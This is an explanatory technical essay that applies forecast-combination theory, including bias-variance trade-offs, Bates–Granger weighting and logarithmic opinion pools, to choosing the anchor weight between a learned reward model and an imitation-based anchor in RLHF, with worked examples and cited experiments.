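# Forecast-combination theory applied to mixing learned rewards with imitation-based anchors

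## Two imperfect estimates of the same value, and three ways to mix them

Forecast combination merges several predictions of one quantity into a single prediction, usually through a weighted average. The review *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) begins the field's history with Francis Galton, who observed at an ox-judging competition in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the animal's weight was remarkably close to the true weight. Statisticians have since studied how to weight each forecast for more than fifty years, and forecasters in retail, energy and epidemiology use the results.

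Developers of AI systems set a similar weight. After a language model has learned to produce text, they usually train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher scores. The scores come from a learned reward, a second model's numerical estimate of how good an answer is. Because that estimate is unreliable, developers also keep the model close to an anchor, typically a copy from before RLHF that learned by imitating text people chose for it. The learned reward and the anchor both give imperfect information about an answer's true value, meaning how good the answer really is. The anchor weight (λ) is the anchor's share of the mixture, and the learned reward gets 1 − λ.

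### How a reward model learns, and why its scores are noisy

A reward model learns from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it and picks the better one. To turn many thousands of such picks into scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

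Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the usual way to train a reward model. The developer takes an existing language model, adds a small output layer that produces one number for each prompt and answer, and trains it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. This loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score, so training raises the scores of the answers annotators chose relative to those they rejected.

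A reward model's scores depend a good deal on chance. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for one answer to the question of who created Superman varied widely. One reason is that a reward model typically learns from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than the language model itself learned from. Training in small random batches, with few passes over the data, adds more variation. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that developers compare only a limited number of prompt–answer pairs, and compare those sparsely.

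The labels are also unreliable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, collected agreement rates from three RLHF projects. Annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in one project and 72% in another, and with the researchers in charge 77% and 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of the learned reward's error is systematic rather than random. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that preferences drift during labelling, that they depend on context and framing, and that a single number has to stand for many different qualities. If annotators as a group overrate confident prose, every reward model trained on their preferences will tend to overrate it too, however many a developer trains. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, the most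 common approach is to train several reward models, in the simplest case from different random seeds, and take the variance of their scores. That variance doesn't reflect errors that all the models share. Calling the learned reward "the noisy component" is therefore a simplification, though a useful one when comparing it with the anchor.

### How an imitation policy learns, and why it leans towards the past

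An imitation policy learns to continue text the way its training data does. At each position it assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the data. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) counts most language-model training as imitation, including both pretraining on large text collections and later fine-tuning on example answers. Both stages use the same loss, but fine-tuning leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model learns to predict only the answers (RLHF Book, *Instruction Fine-Tuning*). The result is a policy, a rule that gives every possible answer y a probability π₀(y).

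If the people who wrote the training examples chose better answers more often, then probable answers tend to be good, and log π₀(y) can serve as a score for quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a formal version of this argument. If the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts, then an imitation model's raw outputs are the optimal values in a particular reward-learning problem, and one can derive a reward function from them. The argument depends on the demonstrations being near-optimal. Ordinary text is full of mediocre answers that many people write and lacks excellent ones that nobody has thought of yet, so log-probability ranks the mediocre answers higher.

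More data does not fix this. Lambert shows in *Regularization* that minimising the imitation loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the training text and the policy, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is smallest when the policy copies the text's distribution exactly, and a larger dataset brings the policy closer to that copy, whatever the quality of the text. Having so much data is also a reason to expect the anchor to be steady, and developers usually freeze it once RLHF begins.

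### Bias, variance and what mixing does to them

Statisticians call these two kinds of error bias and variance. Suppose an answer has a true value of 6, and assume for now that both components use the same scale as true value. If a developer retrained each component many times, the reward model would score the answer 8 half the time and 4 the other half, while the anchor would score it 5 half the time and 3 the other half. Bias is the average error, which is 0 for the reward and −2 for the anchor. Variance is the average squared distance of an estimate from its own average, which is 4 for the reward and 1 for the anchor. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, and it always equals the squared bias plus the variance.

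The plain average of the two estimates has a bias of −1, halfway between their biases. Its variance depends on their covariance, which is the average product of the two estimates' deviations from their own means. The covariance is positive when high reward scores tend to coincide with high anchor scores. Dividing the covariance by the square roots of both variances gives the error correlation (ρ), which lies between −1 and 1.

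| Estimate of a true value of 6 | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Anchor alone | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Average of both, ρ = 0 | −1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| Average of both, ρ = 1 | −1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Average of both, ρ = −1 | −1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The anchor is the worse estimate in this example, and averaging it in still removes almost half of the reward's error when the two err independently. For an arbitrary weight, with biases b, variances v and covariance c, the formula is

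MSE(λ) = (λ·b_anchor + (1 − λ)·b_reward)² + λ²·v_anchor + (1 − λ)²·v_reward + 2λ(1 − λ)·c

Much of the disagreement over λ is about how well anyone can know the five quantities on the right-hand side, and whether they change once training begins.

### Adding scores

The simplest way to mix them is to compute (1 − λ)·r(y) + λ·log π₀(y) for several candidate answers and either return the one with the highest total or draw one at random, favouring high totals. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses a looser version with separate weights on the log-probability and the reward, either of which can be negative. The method was tested on multiple-choice science questions, using a vision-language model and an artificial reward with adjustable accuracy. The best weight on the model's log-probability was close to zero when the reward was very accurate and larger when its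 accuracy was middling. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing on those questions, the best weight on the reward was negative, because a reliably wrong score is still informative.

### The KL penalty as an opinion pool

Most RLHF mixes the two components in a less visible way, through a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the trained policy's probabilities depart from the anchor's. By Lambert's account it was still the most popular device of its kind in 2026. The algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

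J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β·KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

and β is a positive number that the developer picks. The solution takes a few lines. Pull out −β, so that J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β]. Define a new distribution π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The square bracket then equals log(π(y)/π\*(y)) − log Z, and therefore J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π\*) + β·log Z. The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is π\* itself:

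π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), or in logarithms, log π\*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The penalty thus adds log-probability and reward, just as the first method does, with β setting their relative weight. Suppose the anchor gives a familiar answer a probability of 0.8 and a new one 0.2, and the new answer's learned reward is higher by 1. The optimal policy then produces the new answer 29% of the time at β = 2, 40% at β = 1, and 65% at β = 0.5.

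Statisticians call a mixture of this shape a geometric or logarithmic opinion pool. It merges several people's probabilities by raising each to a power (that person's weight), multiplying the results and rescaling them to sum to 1. Dietrich and List (2014) define it in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* and cite Genest and Zidek (1986), *Combining Probability Distributions*, as the classic review of such methods. RLHF fits this definition if we treat the reward as an opinion of its own, q(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). Then π\* ∝ π₀·q^(1/β), a pool in which the anchor has weight 1 and the reward has weight 1/β.

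Dietrich and List require the weights of a geometric pool to sum to 1, and the weights here do not. We can get the same result with weights that do by setting λ = β/(1 + β), pooling the two opinions with weight λ on the anchor and 1 − λ on the reward, and raising the pool to the power (1 + β)/β before rescaling. The extra power shifts probability toward the likelier answers without changing their order. The split is even at β = 1, and the anchor gets about 9% of the weight at β = 0.1.

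Dietrich and List show that when the weights sum to 1, it makes no difference whether people update on shared evidence before or after pooling. In their proof, the shared evidence enters the pool raised to a power equal to that sum. Under a KL penalty the sum is 1 + 1/β, so evidence common to the anchor and the reward counts twice at β = 1 and eleven times at β = 0.1. These figures are deduced from the proof, not measured in a language model. The repeated counting is less worrying if the anchor and the reward draw on separate information. In that case Dietrich and List favour multiplying probabilities outright, as the KL penalty does at β = 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalty similarly, treating π₀ as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as evidence and π\* as the Bayesian posterior. However, the reward may not be entirely fresh evidence, since reward models usually start out as language models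 themselves.

Any answer with zero probability under the anchor also has zero probability under the pool, whatever the value of β, because the pool multiplies by the anchor's probability. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the same property in training, where the penalised optimum only reweights answers that the base model already supports.

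### Averaging actions

Where actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, one can average the actions themselves. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a car-following task, a racing simulator and a pole balanced on a cart. Their anchor was a controller that engineers designed from a rough model of the system, so it did not come from imitation, but it had the same character, stable and somewhat short of the best. With κ for the strength of the pull towards it, the mixed action is

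u = (1/(1 + κ))·u_learned + (κ/(1 + κ))·u_anchor

The anchor weight is κ/(1 + κ), the same function of κ that the KL penalty gives for β. The two match because a logarithmic pool of two bell-shaped distributions with equal spread is centred on the weighted average of their centres.

Cheng and colleagues prove that mixing multiplies the variance from the learning process by (1/(1 + κ))². They measure bias as the distance between the mixed policy and the best one, and show that after learning converges it is at most κ/(1 + κ) times the anchor's own distance from the best policy. At κ = 1, a quarter of the variance remains and the bias is at most half the anchor's distance. This form of mixing comes closest to the statistical formula. But, as Cheng and colleagues warn, the theorem concerns the policy and not the reward it earns. A policy can be closer to the best one and still earn less reward.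 For example, if one controller passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average drives into it. There is also no comparable way to average two paragraphs of text.

### What carries over from forecasting

The error formula holds for any two estimates of the same quantity, including the value of an answer to a prompt. The other tools of forecast combination apply less well to answers.

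Two forecasts of inflation are both in per cent, but a learned reward has no natural unit. Doubling every reward together with β produces exactly the same policy. Log-probability has a unit, but its value falls with every added token, so it penalizes long answers for their length alone. For this reason, Wang and colleagues divided it by the number of tokens in their tests on arithmetic problems. An anchor weight of 0.5 therefore has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scales of both scores.

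The zero point is also arbitrary. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, and because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. These constants don't change the KL optimum either, because Z absorbs them. So much of what a forecaster would call bias is harmless here. In the example above, the anchor's bias of −2 would do no damage if it applied to every answer. But suppose a familiar answer has a true value of 5 and a new one 6, and the anchor scores the familiar answer correctly but gives the new one 4 on average, which puts them in the wrong order. Only bias that differs between answers to the same prompt matters, so the biases, variances and covariance in the formula should describe differences between such answers.

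Adding the same constant to every answer's reward should not change the policy, but it does under a formula from Banerjee and colleagues. They scale the penalty by the variance σ²(y) of each answer's reward, so that noisier scores count for less, and give the optimum as π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/(βσ²(y))). The constant changes the policy because the formula divides it by a different variance for each answer. Solving the maximisation with the constraint that probabilities sum to 1 replaces r(y) with r(y) − μ, where μ is a baseline common to all answers to the prompt. An added constant then raises r(y) and μ equally and cancels out.

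Forecasters also learn how accurate their forecasts were. Once the statistics office publishes the inflation figure, the error of every inflation forecast is known. True value can seldom be observed like this. A gold label, meaning a trusted measurement of it, is easy to get where an answer key exists, as with multiple-choice questions. Elsewhere researchers often use a substitute. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, tested policies trained on their ten reward models by using another, publicly available reward model as the "true" reward. This test would miss any mistake that all these models share.

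Wang and colleagues' forecasting review takes the forecasts as given, produced by separate models that do not interfere with one another. This does not hold when a policy is being trained, because the policy searches for answers with a high combined score and so finds answers that the learned reward scores too highly (over-optimisation). Unlike a forecast, the anchor also has a purpose other than estimating value. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward were perfect. A developer may want a strong anchor simply to keep the output varied and fluent, and the β that achieves this need not be the one that minimises error.

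### Four positions on the weight

One approach is to estimate the weight by measuring both components against gold labels and choosing the λ with the smallest error, which assumes that the error formula's inputs can be known. Another is to fix the weight in advance, because simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly been found to match or beat averages with estimated optimal weights, a finding known as the forecast-combination puzzle. A third is shrinkage, which comes from a different branch of statistics and pulls each noisy reward towards the anchor by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. The last is to treat the anchor as a limit on how far the policy may move and let the learned reward alone decide within that limit, with no averaging. The theorems and track records behind these approaches come largely from forecasting and statistical estimation, so applying them to AI is partly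 deduction, and experiments on AI systems have so far tested only some of the steps in that deduction.

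## The case for estimating the best weight

The oldest method for weighting two forecasts is to base each one's weight on its past errors. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, did this with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reports that most forecasters regard this work and two studies by Reid (1968, 1969) as the start of their field.

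Bates and Granger argued against choosing the better of two forecasts and discarding the other, as statisticians and businesses usually did. The discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information, either because it uses data that the other leaves out or because it assumes a different relationship between the variables. Bates and Granger were more cautious about the second case, where combining doesn't always improve on the better forecast. An anchor and a learned reward fit the first case fairly well, since the anchor comes from text and the reward from annotators' comparisons. So even a developer who is sure that the reward is the better estimate has a statistical reason to keep some weight on the anchor.

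### Deriving the best weight

Bates and Granger's formula is for unbiased forecasts, and the anchor is biased. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2023) gives the version needed here. In its main medical example, a small randomised trial gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of a treatment's effect, while a large set of patient records gives a steadier estimate that may be biased. Applying the formula to a reward and an anchor is a deduction that assumes both scores are on the same scale as true value and the learned reward is unbiased.

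Let σ_u² and σ_b² be the variances of the reward and the anchor, σ_bu their covariance, and μ the anchor's bias. With the reward's bias set to zero, the error formula from the previous section becomes

MSE(λ) = λ²(μ² + σ_b²) + (1 − λ)²σ_u² + 2λ(1 − λ)σ_bu

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of λ gives

MSE(λ) = Dλ² − 2(σ_u² − σ_bu)λ + σ_u², where D = μ² + σ_u² + σ_b² − 2σ_bu

This is a parabola in λ. D is the average squared gap between the anchor's score and the reward's score, so it is positive unless the two always agree, and the parabola opens upwards. Its slope is 2Dλ − 2(σ_u² − σ_bu), which is zero at the lowest point:

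λ\* = (σ_u² − σ_bu)/(μ² + σ_u² + σ_b² − 2σ_bu)

When the covariance is zero, the formula weights each component by the inverse of its mean squared error, whether that error comes from bias or noise. A component with half the mean squared error of the other gets twice the weight. A noisier reward therefore raises the best anchor weight, λ\*, and a noisier or more biased anchor lowers it. A nonzero covariance can change λ\* substantially, as a later section explains.

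### What a wrong weight costs

The same parabola gives the price of missing λ\*. Since σ_u² − σ_bu equals Dλ\*, we can write the error as Dλ² − 2Dλ\*λ + σ_u², and completing the square turns this into

MSE(λ) = MSE(λ\*) + D(λ − λ\*)²

Any other weight therefore adds D(λ − λ\*)² to the smallest possible error. Doubling the distance from λ\* quadruples this added error, which is largest where the two components disagree most.

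If the reward has variance 4, the anchor has variance 1 and a bias of 1, and their covariance is zero, then D is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and λ\* is 4/6, or 2/3.

| Anchor weight | Mean squared error | Cost of missing λ\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward alone) | 4 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.67 (the best weight) | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 (best if the anchor had no bias) | 1.44 | 0.11 |
| 1 (anchor alone) | 2 | 0.67 |

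The best mixture's error is a third of the reward's and two thirds of the anchor's. SMU's lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* call this "diversification pays", meaning that the best combination of two unbiased forecasts never has a larger error variance than the better of the two. The result also holds for a biased anchor, because using either component alone is a point on the parabola and the best mixture is its lowest point.

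Most of the gain comes from mixing at all. Going from the reward alone to equal weights removes 2.5 units of error, and going from equal weights to the best weight removes only another 0.17. In this example, an estimated weight beats equal weights only if it falls between 0.5 and 0.83. The main objection to estimating weights is that noisy estimates often fall outside such a range.

The case for measuring is stronger when the components differ more. If the anchor's bias were 5, the best anchor weight would be 4/30, or about 0.13. A developer who knew both variances but ignored the bias would choose 0.8 and get an error of 16.8, more than four times that of the reward alone. Equal weights would give an error of 7.5, also worse than the reward alone. Oberst and colleagues point out more generally that if the weight ignores bias, the mixture's error has no upper limit as the bias grows.

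### Why the weight needs gold labels

A developer can estimate part of the formula for λ\* without gold labels. D is an average squared gap between two scores, so once the scores share a scale, the developer can estimate it by scoring many answers with both components. The numerator, σ_u² − σ_bu, is harder to estimate because it depends on the reward's errors.

Without any outside measurement of the truth, Oberst and colleagues estimate μ² by the squared difference between the two estimates and insert it into the formula along with estimated variances. In their simulations with two uncorrelated estimators of equal variance, the combination beat the unbiased estimator until the bias reached about two standard errors. It did worst at somewhat larger biases, which were big enough to harm the estimate but still hard to detect. The researchers explain that no combination can beat the unbiased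 estimator at every level of bias when estimating a single unknown quantity.

Even this limited success depends on knowing which of the two estimates is unbiased. In medicine, randomisation provides that knowledge. Nothing comparable guarantees that a learned reward is unbiased, so a gap between reward and anchor may come from bias in the reward. The developer can't tell from the size of the gap which component is wrong, and has to compare both with gold labels.

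### Fitting the weight by regression

Gold labels make it unnecessary to estimate the variances one by one. Granger and Ramanathan (*Journal of Forecasting*, 1984) treated the choice of weights as a regression of past outcomes on past forecasts.

The simplest version forces the weights to sum to 1. Suppose that an answer has a gold label of 6, the reward scored it 8 and the anchor scored it 5. The reward's score should have been 2 lower, and the anchor's score is 3 lower, so this answer on its own suggests an anchor weight of 2/3. Another answer will suggest something else. Least squares averages these suggestions, and it counts an answer more heavily the larger the squared gap between the two scores. For gold labels g, reward scores u and anchor scores b, the estimate is

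λ̂ = Σ(g − u)(b − u) / Σ(b − u)²

As the number of labels grows, the numerator (per label) approaches σ_u² − σ_bu and the denominator approaches D, so the estimate approaches λ\*. Wang and colleagues note in their forecasting review that this constrained regression gives the same weights as Bates and Granger's method.

Granger and Ramanathan also tried letting the weights sum to any number, and then adding a constant. They recommended the version with the constant, which forecast quarterly hog prices better than weights summing to 1, both on the data used for fitting and on later data. A constant helps because it can cancel a steady bias. If the anchor in the running example were always too high by 1, subtracting 1 would leave two unbiased estimates, and the best mixture would have an error of 0.8 instead of 1.33.

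Only part of this advice applies to language models. Adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answer to a prompt scores highest, and it can't correct the anchor's preference for familiar answers, because that bias differs from one answer to the next. But free weights matter more for language models than for hog prices. A learned reward and a log-probability have no common unit, so requiring their weights to sum to 1 means little until someone has rescaled them. An unconstrained regression rescales and weights them in one step.

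Adding free coefficients to a regression never worsens its fit to the training data, but it may worsen its predictions on new data. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, made this argument in reply to Granger and Ramanathan and found small gains from restricting the weights on forecasts of gross national product. The forecasting review also describes 1992 work by Gunter and by Aksu and Gunter, in which nonnegative weights did at least as well as the simple average and better than other regression weights.

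Forecasters also have to decide how far back to look. The review describes five procedures that Bates and Granger proposed. The simplest weights each forecast by the inverse of its summed squared errors over a recent window. Others give recent errors more influence or blend the new weight with the previous one, so the weights can adjust as a forecast gets better or worse. Two also use the covariance between the forecasts' errors, though Bates and Granger suspected that covariances are often too poorly estimated to be worth including. A developer training a language model has a similar reason to keep measuring, since the policy's answers change during training and the reward model may be less accurate on the new ones.

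### Weights for learned controllers

Engineers who mix a learned controller with a hand-designed one have tried several ways of setting the weight from evidence. In the work by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, a stronger pull towards the hand-designed controller (a higher κ) reduces variance but allows more bias. Their theorem does not give the right value of κ, which depends on how far the hand-designed controller is from the best policy, and nobody knows that in advance.

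They therefore tried a range of fixed values, repeating the training five or six times for each. The best was about 4 for balancing a pole on a cart and about 5 for following another car, which correspond to anchor weights of 0.80 and 0.83. Results were poor and varied widely from run to run when the anchor had less weight, and raising its weight above the best value made them steadier but worse. This pattern fits the parabola, although the experiments measured reward and the parabola describes squared error. The anchors were far from perfect. Cheng and colleagues designed the one for the pole from a model whose masses and lengths were wrong by about 60%, and it still worked best with four fifths of the weight.

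They also tested a weight that changes from moment to moment. The learning algorithm keeps a prediction of future reward, and after each step one can compare that prediction with the reward received plus the prediction for the next situation. The difference, δ, is called the temporal-difference error. Cheng and colleagues set

κ = κ_max·(1 − exp(−C·|δ|))

so the hand-designed controller has more influence where the learned predictions have been poor. The adaptive weight performed well in all three tasks and produced the best policy in the racing simulator. It follows Bates and Granger's principle, with two qualifications. The engineer still has to choose κ_max and C, and δ measures how well the learned predictions agree with the next reward and with each other, which isn't the same as their distance from the truth. Cheng and colleagues name a further limitation, which is that the method needs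 a reasonable anchor, and they had not worked out how bad an anchor could be and still help.

Later work made the weight depend more closely on the situation. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021), each controller outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the less uncertain one dominates the combination. The team tested this on real robots in a navigation task and a reaching task. When a robot met a situation unfamiliar from the learned policy's training, the cautious hand-designed controller took over. Combining Gaussian distributions in the standard Bayesian way weights each by the inverse of its variance, which is the formula for λ\* with μ and σ_bu set to zero. A controller that reports low uncertainty but is wrong would therefore get too much weight.

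Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, train a small neural network to output the anchor weight for each situation. The weight starts close to 1, so a safety-focused controller almost entirely determines the action at first, which is desirable when setting drug doses for a new patient, for example. Training then adjusts the weight to maximise the predicted reward of the mixed action. Tian and colleagues prove that if the learned policy converges to the best policy, the anchor weight that maximises reward is zero. The formula for λ\* gives the same result, because its numerator is zero when the learned component has no error.

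The learning system itself makes the predictions that set this weight, so an overconfident learner could reduce the anchor's weight too early. To guard against this, Tian and colleagues train two predictors and use the lower estimate. The controller also observes the real outcomes of its actions, which correct the predictions over time. A chatbot trained on a fixed reward model has no other source of feedback, so the reward model's mistakes remain uncorrected.

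### Fitting signed weights for language models

The nearest direct application to language models is *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* by Wang and colleagues. SLOP, short for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", extends the pool from the previous section to any number of models. Each model i gives an answer y a score s_i(y), which is the log-probability for a language model and the reward for a reward model. The pool gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(Σ ω_i·s_i(y)), where the weights ω_i can be any size, positive or negative.

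Nobody can compute this distribution over all possible texts, so Wang and colleagues apply it to a sample of answers. They fit the weights as follows:

1. Collect some prompts for which gold labels are available, and have the reference model (the anchor) write a number of candidate answers to each.
2. Score every candidate with every model in the pool, and record its gold label.
3. Start with all weights at 1. For each prompt, give every candidate a probability proportional to exp(Σ ω_i·s_i(y) − s_1(y)), where s_1 is the reference model's score. The subtraction is there because the reference model has already favoured its own likely answers by writing them.
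4. Work out the average gold label that random draws with these probabilities would earn. If desired, subtract a small penalty on large weights.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that raises this figure, and repeat from the third step. Wang and colleagues did so 500 times.

After that, the weights stay fixed and the system needs no more gold labels. To answer a new prompt, it samples candidates and either draws one using the fitted probabilities or takes the one with the highest weighted score.

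Bates and Granger minimised squared error, whereas this procedure maximises the quality of the answers, so a best weight may not exist. If a model scores the right answer highest on every prompt, increasing its weight always helps, because the pool then puts more probability on the right answer. The penalty in the fourth step stops the weights from growing without limit. The ratios between weights determine each model's relative influence on the pool, and their overall size determines how strongly the pool favours its top answer.

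The first experiment, introduced in the previous section, used multiple-choice science questions from ScienceQA and pooled one anchor, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an artificial reward of adjustable accuracy. Wang and colleagues fitted the two weights on 200 questions and tested them on 4,041 others. Sampling from the anchor gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. Following the reward alone gave exactly the reward's own accuracy, however high or low that was. The fitted pool generally did better than either component. When the researchers did not allow negative weights, accuracy fell back to the anchor's level as the reward got worse, so the fit in effect gave a useless reward almost no weight. Two other vision-language models gave similar results.

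With negative weights allowed, accuracy rose again as the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%. To see why, suppose a question has K options and the reward gives 1 point to one of them, picking the correct option with probability q and otherwise a wrong option at random. If its mistakes are independent of the anchor's, then by Bayes' theorem the best weight on the reward is log(q(K − 1)/(1 − q)). For two options, this is 2.2 when the reward is right 90% of the time, zero at 50%, and −2.2 at 10%. The weight changes sign at the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% for two options and 25% for four. ScienceQA questions have between two and five options and an overall guessing rate of roughly 40%, so a single weight for all of them changes sign near that figure.

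It would be risky to count on this with a real reward model. The artificial reward was wrong at a constant rate, so its past errors were a good guide to its later ones. A trained reward model that is unreliable on one kind of prompt may be accurate on another, and a negative weight would then penalise good answers.

The second experiment had no separate reward model. Wang and colleagues pooled four small language models (Gemma-3-1B, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini) on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They sampled up to 200 answers to each problem from one model and chose among them using all four models' log-probabilities per token. They again used 200 problems for fitting and the remaining 1,119 for testing. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over different numbers of sampled answers. The "best simple rule" is whichever rule turned out most accurate when answers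 were picked either by one model's score or by the plain sum of all four. "Equal weights" leaves every weight at its starting value of 1, which differs from the plain sum because of the subtraction in the third step.

| Model writing the answers | No selection | Best simple rule | Equal weights | Fitted weights, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
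| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Fitted weights beat equal weights by 5 to 10 percentage points in three cases and tied in the fourth. This is good evidence for estimating weights when the components differ greatly in quality, as they did here. Phi-3.5-mini solved 81.5% of the problems unaided, and Gemma-3-1B solved 43.7%. Fitted weights beat the best simple rule by at most 3.4 points, and this advantage disappeared when the strongest model wrote the answers.

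The weights were erratic. Although the four models and the kind of problem stayed the same, the weight on Gemma-3-1B ranged from −9.4 to 4.7 depending on which model wrote the answers, and the weight on Qwen2-1.5B ranged from −2.4 to 12.7. Phi-3.5-mini always had the largest weight, but it ranged from 8.8 to 35. Some of this variation may be justified, since each model writes different answers and makes different mistakes. Another likely reason follows from the formula for the loss from a wrong weight. When two models nearly always agree, D is small, so very different weights lead to almost the same choices, and the data can't be used to tell which weights are better. The pool may still choose well on similar problems, but it would be a mistake to read its weights as a measure of how trustworthy each model is, or to expect them to carry over to another task.

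Wang and colleagues also tried to calculate the weights directly. A model's margin is the amount by which it scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. If the models' margins follow a joint normal distribution with means m and covariance matrix Σ, the weights that most often put the correct answer first are proportional to Σ⁻¹m. When the margins are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to the model's average margin divided by the variance of that margin. This resembles Bates and Granger's rule, except that the average margin adjusts for differences in scale and makes the weight negative for a model that scores wrong answers higher on average.

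For example, suppose an anchor and a reward both have an average margin of 1, but the anchor's variance is 1 and the reward's is 4. The best weighting gives the anchor four times the reward's weight, and the pool then picks the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 84% for the anchor alone and 69% for the reward alone. Equal weights give 81%, which is worse than using the anchor alone.

On GSM8K, this shortcut came within a point of the fitted weights when Qwen3-0.6B or Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers, but fell about three points below them with Qwen2-1.5B. With Gemma-3-1B it reached only 43.4%, slightly worse than no selection, because the covariance matrix was almost impossible to invert reliably and small errors in the estimated covariances became large errors in the weights. Ignoring the covariances, as Bates and Granger would have advised, raised accuracy to 47.1% with Gemma-3-1B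 but lowered it from 62.9% to 57.2% with Qwen2-1.5B.

Wang and colleagues describe their experiments as narrow. They had a single desktop graphics card, used small models, and tested only question answering and mathematics, where an answer key supplies the gold labels. They did not test safety goals such as resisting jailbreaks or reducing toxic output. Neither experiment pooled an anchor with a reward model trained on human preferences, the combination developers use in RLHF. Both used the weights only to select among answers a fixed model had already written, not to train a policy. Wang and colleagues also warn that the fitted weights could amplify undesirable behaviour if the signal used for fitting is misaligned.

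## The case for a fixed weight

Forecasters have estimated combination weights since 1969, but for most of that time the plain average has done about as well as the estimated weights. This is puzzling, because an estimation procedure can produce equal weights whenever they are best. If the same holds for a learned reward and an anchor, fixing the anchor weight in advance saves the gold labels needed to estimate it and avoids erratic weights like those in the SLOP experiments.

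### The record of the simple average

Clemen's 1989 review had a bibliography of more than 200 items, according to Wallis's *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later* (2011). Clemen asked why the simple average works so well and under what conditions other methods work better. In *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Qian, Rolling and colleagues credit James Stock and Mark Watson with naming the forecast combination puzzle.

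Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and, on average, did worse than a benchmark based only on past growth. Combinations often beat that benchmark. The most successful combinations depended least on each forecast's recent accuracy, and the mean does not depend on it at all. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stable environment.

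Results from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters are more mixed. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried trimmed means, weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and several other schemes. Few beat the simple average for economic growth or unemployment, though more did for inflation. When many schemes are tried, some will win by luck, and after a statistical correction for this, the team cautioned against expecting the gains to last. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone were more optimistic in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, which used the same survey and found estimated weights workable even with many forecasters, as long as the weights are positive and sum to one.

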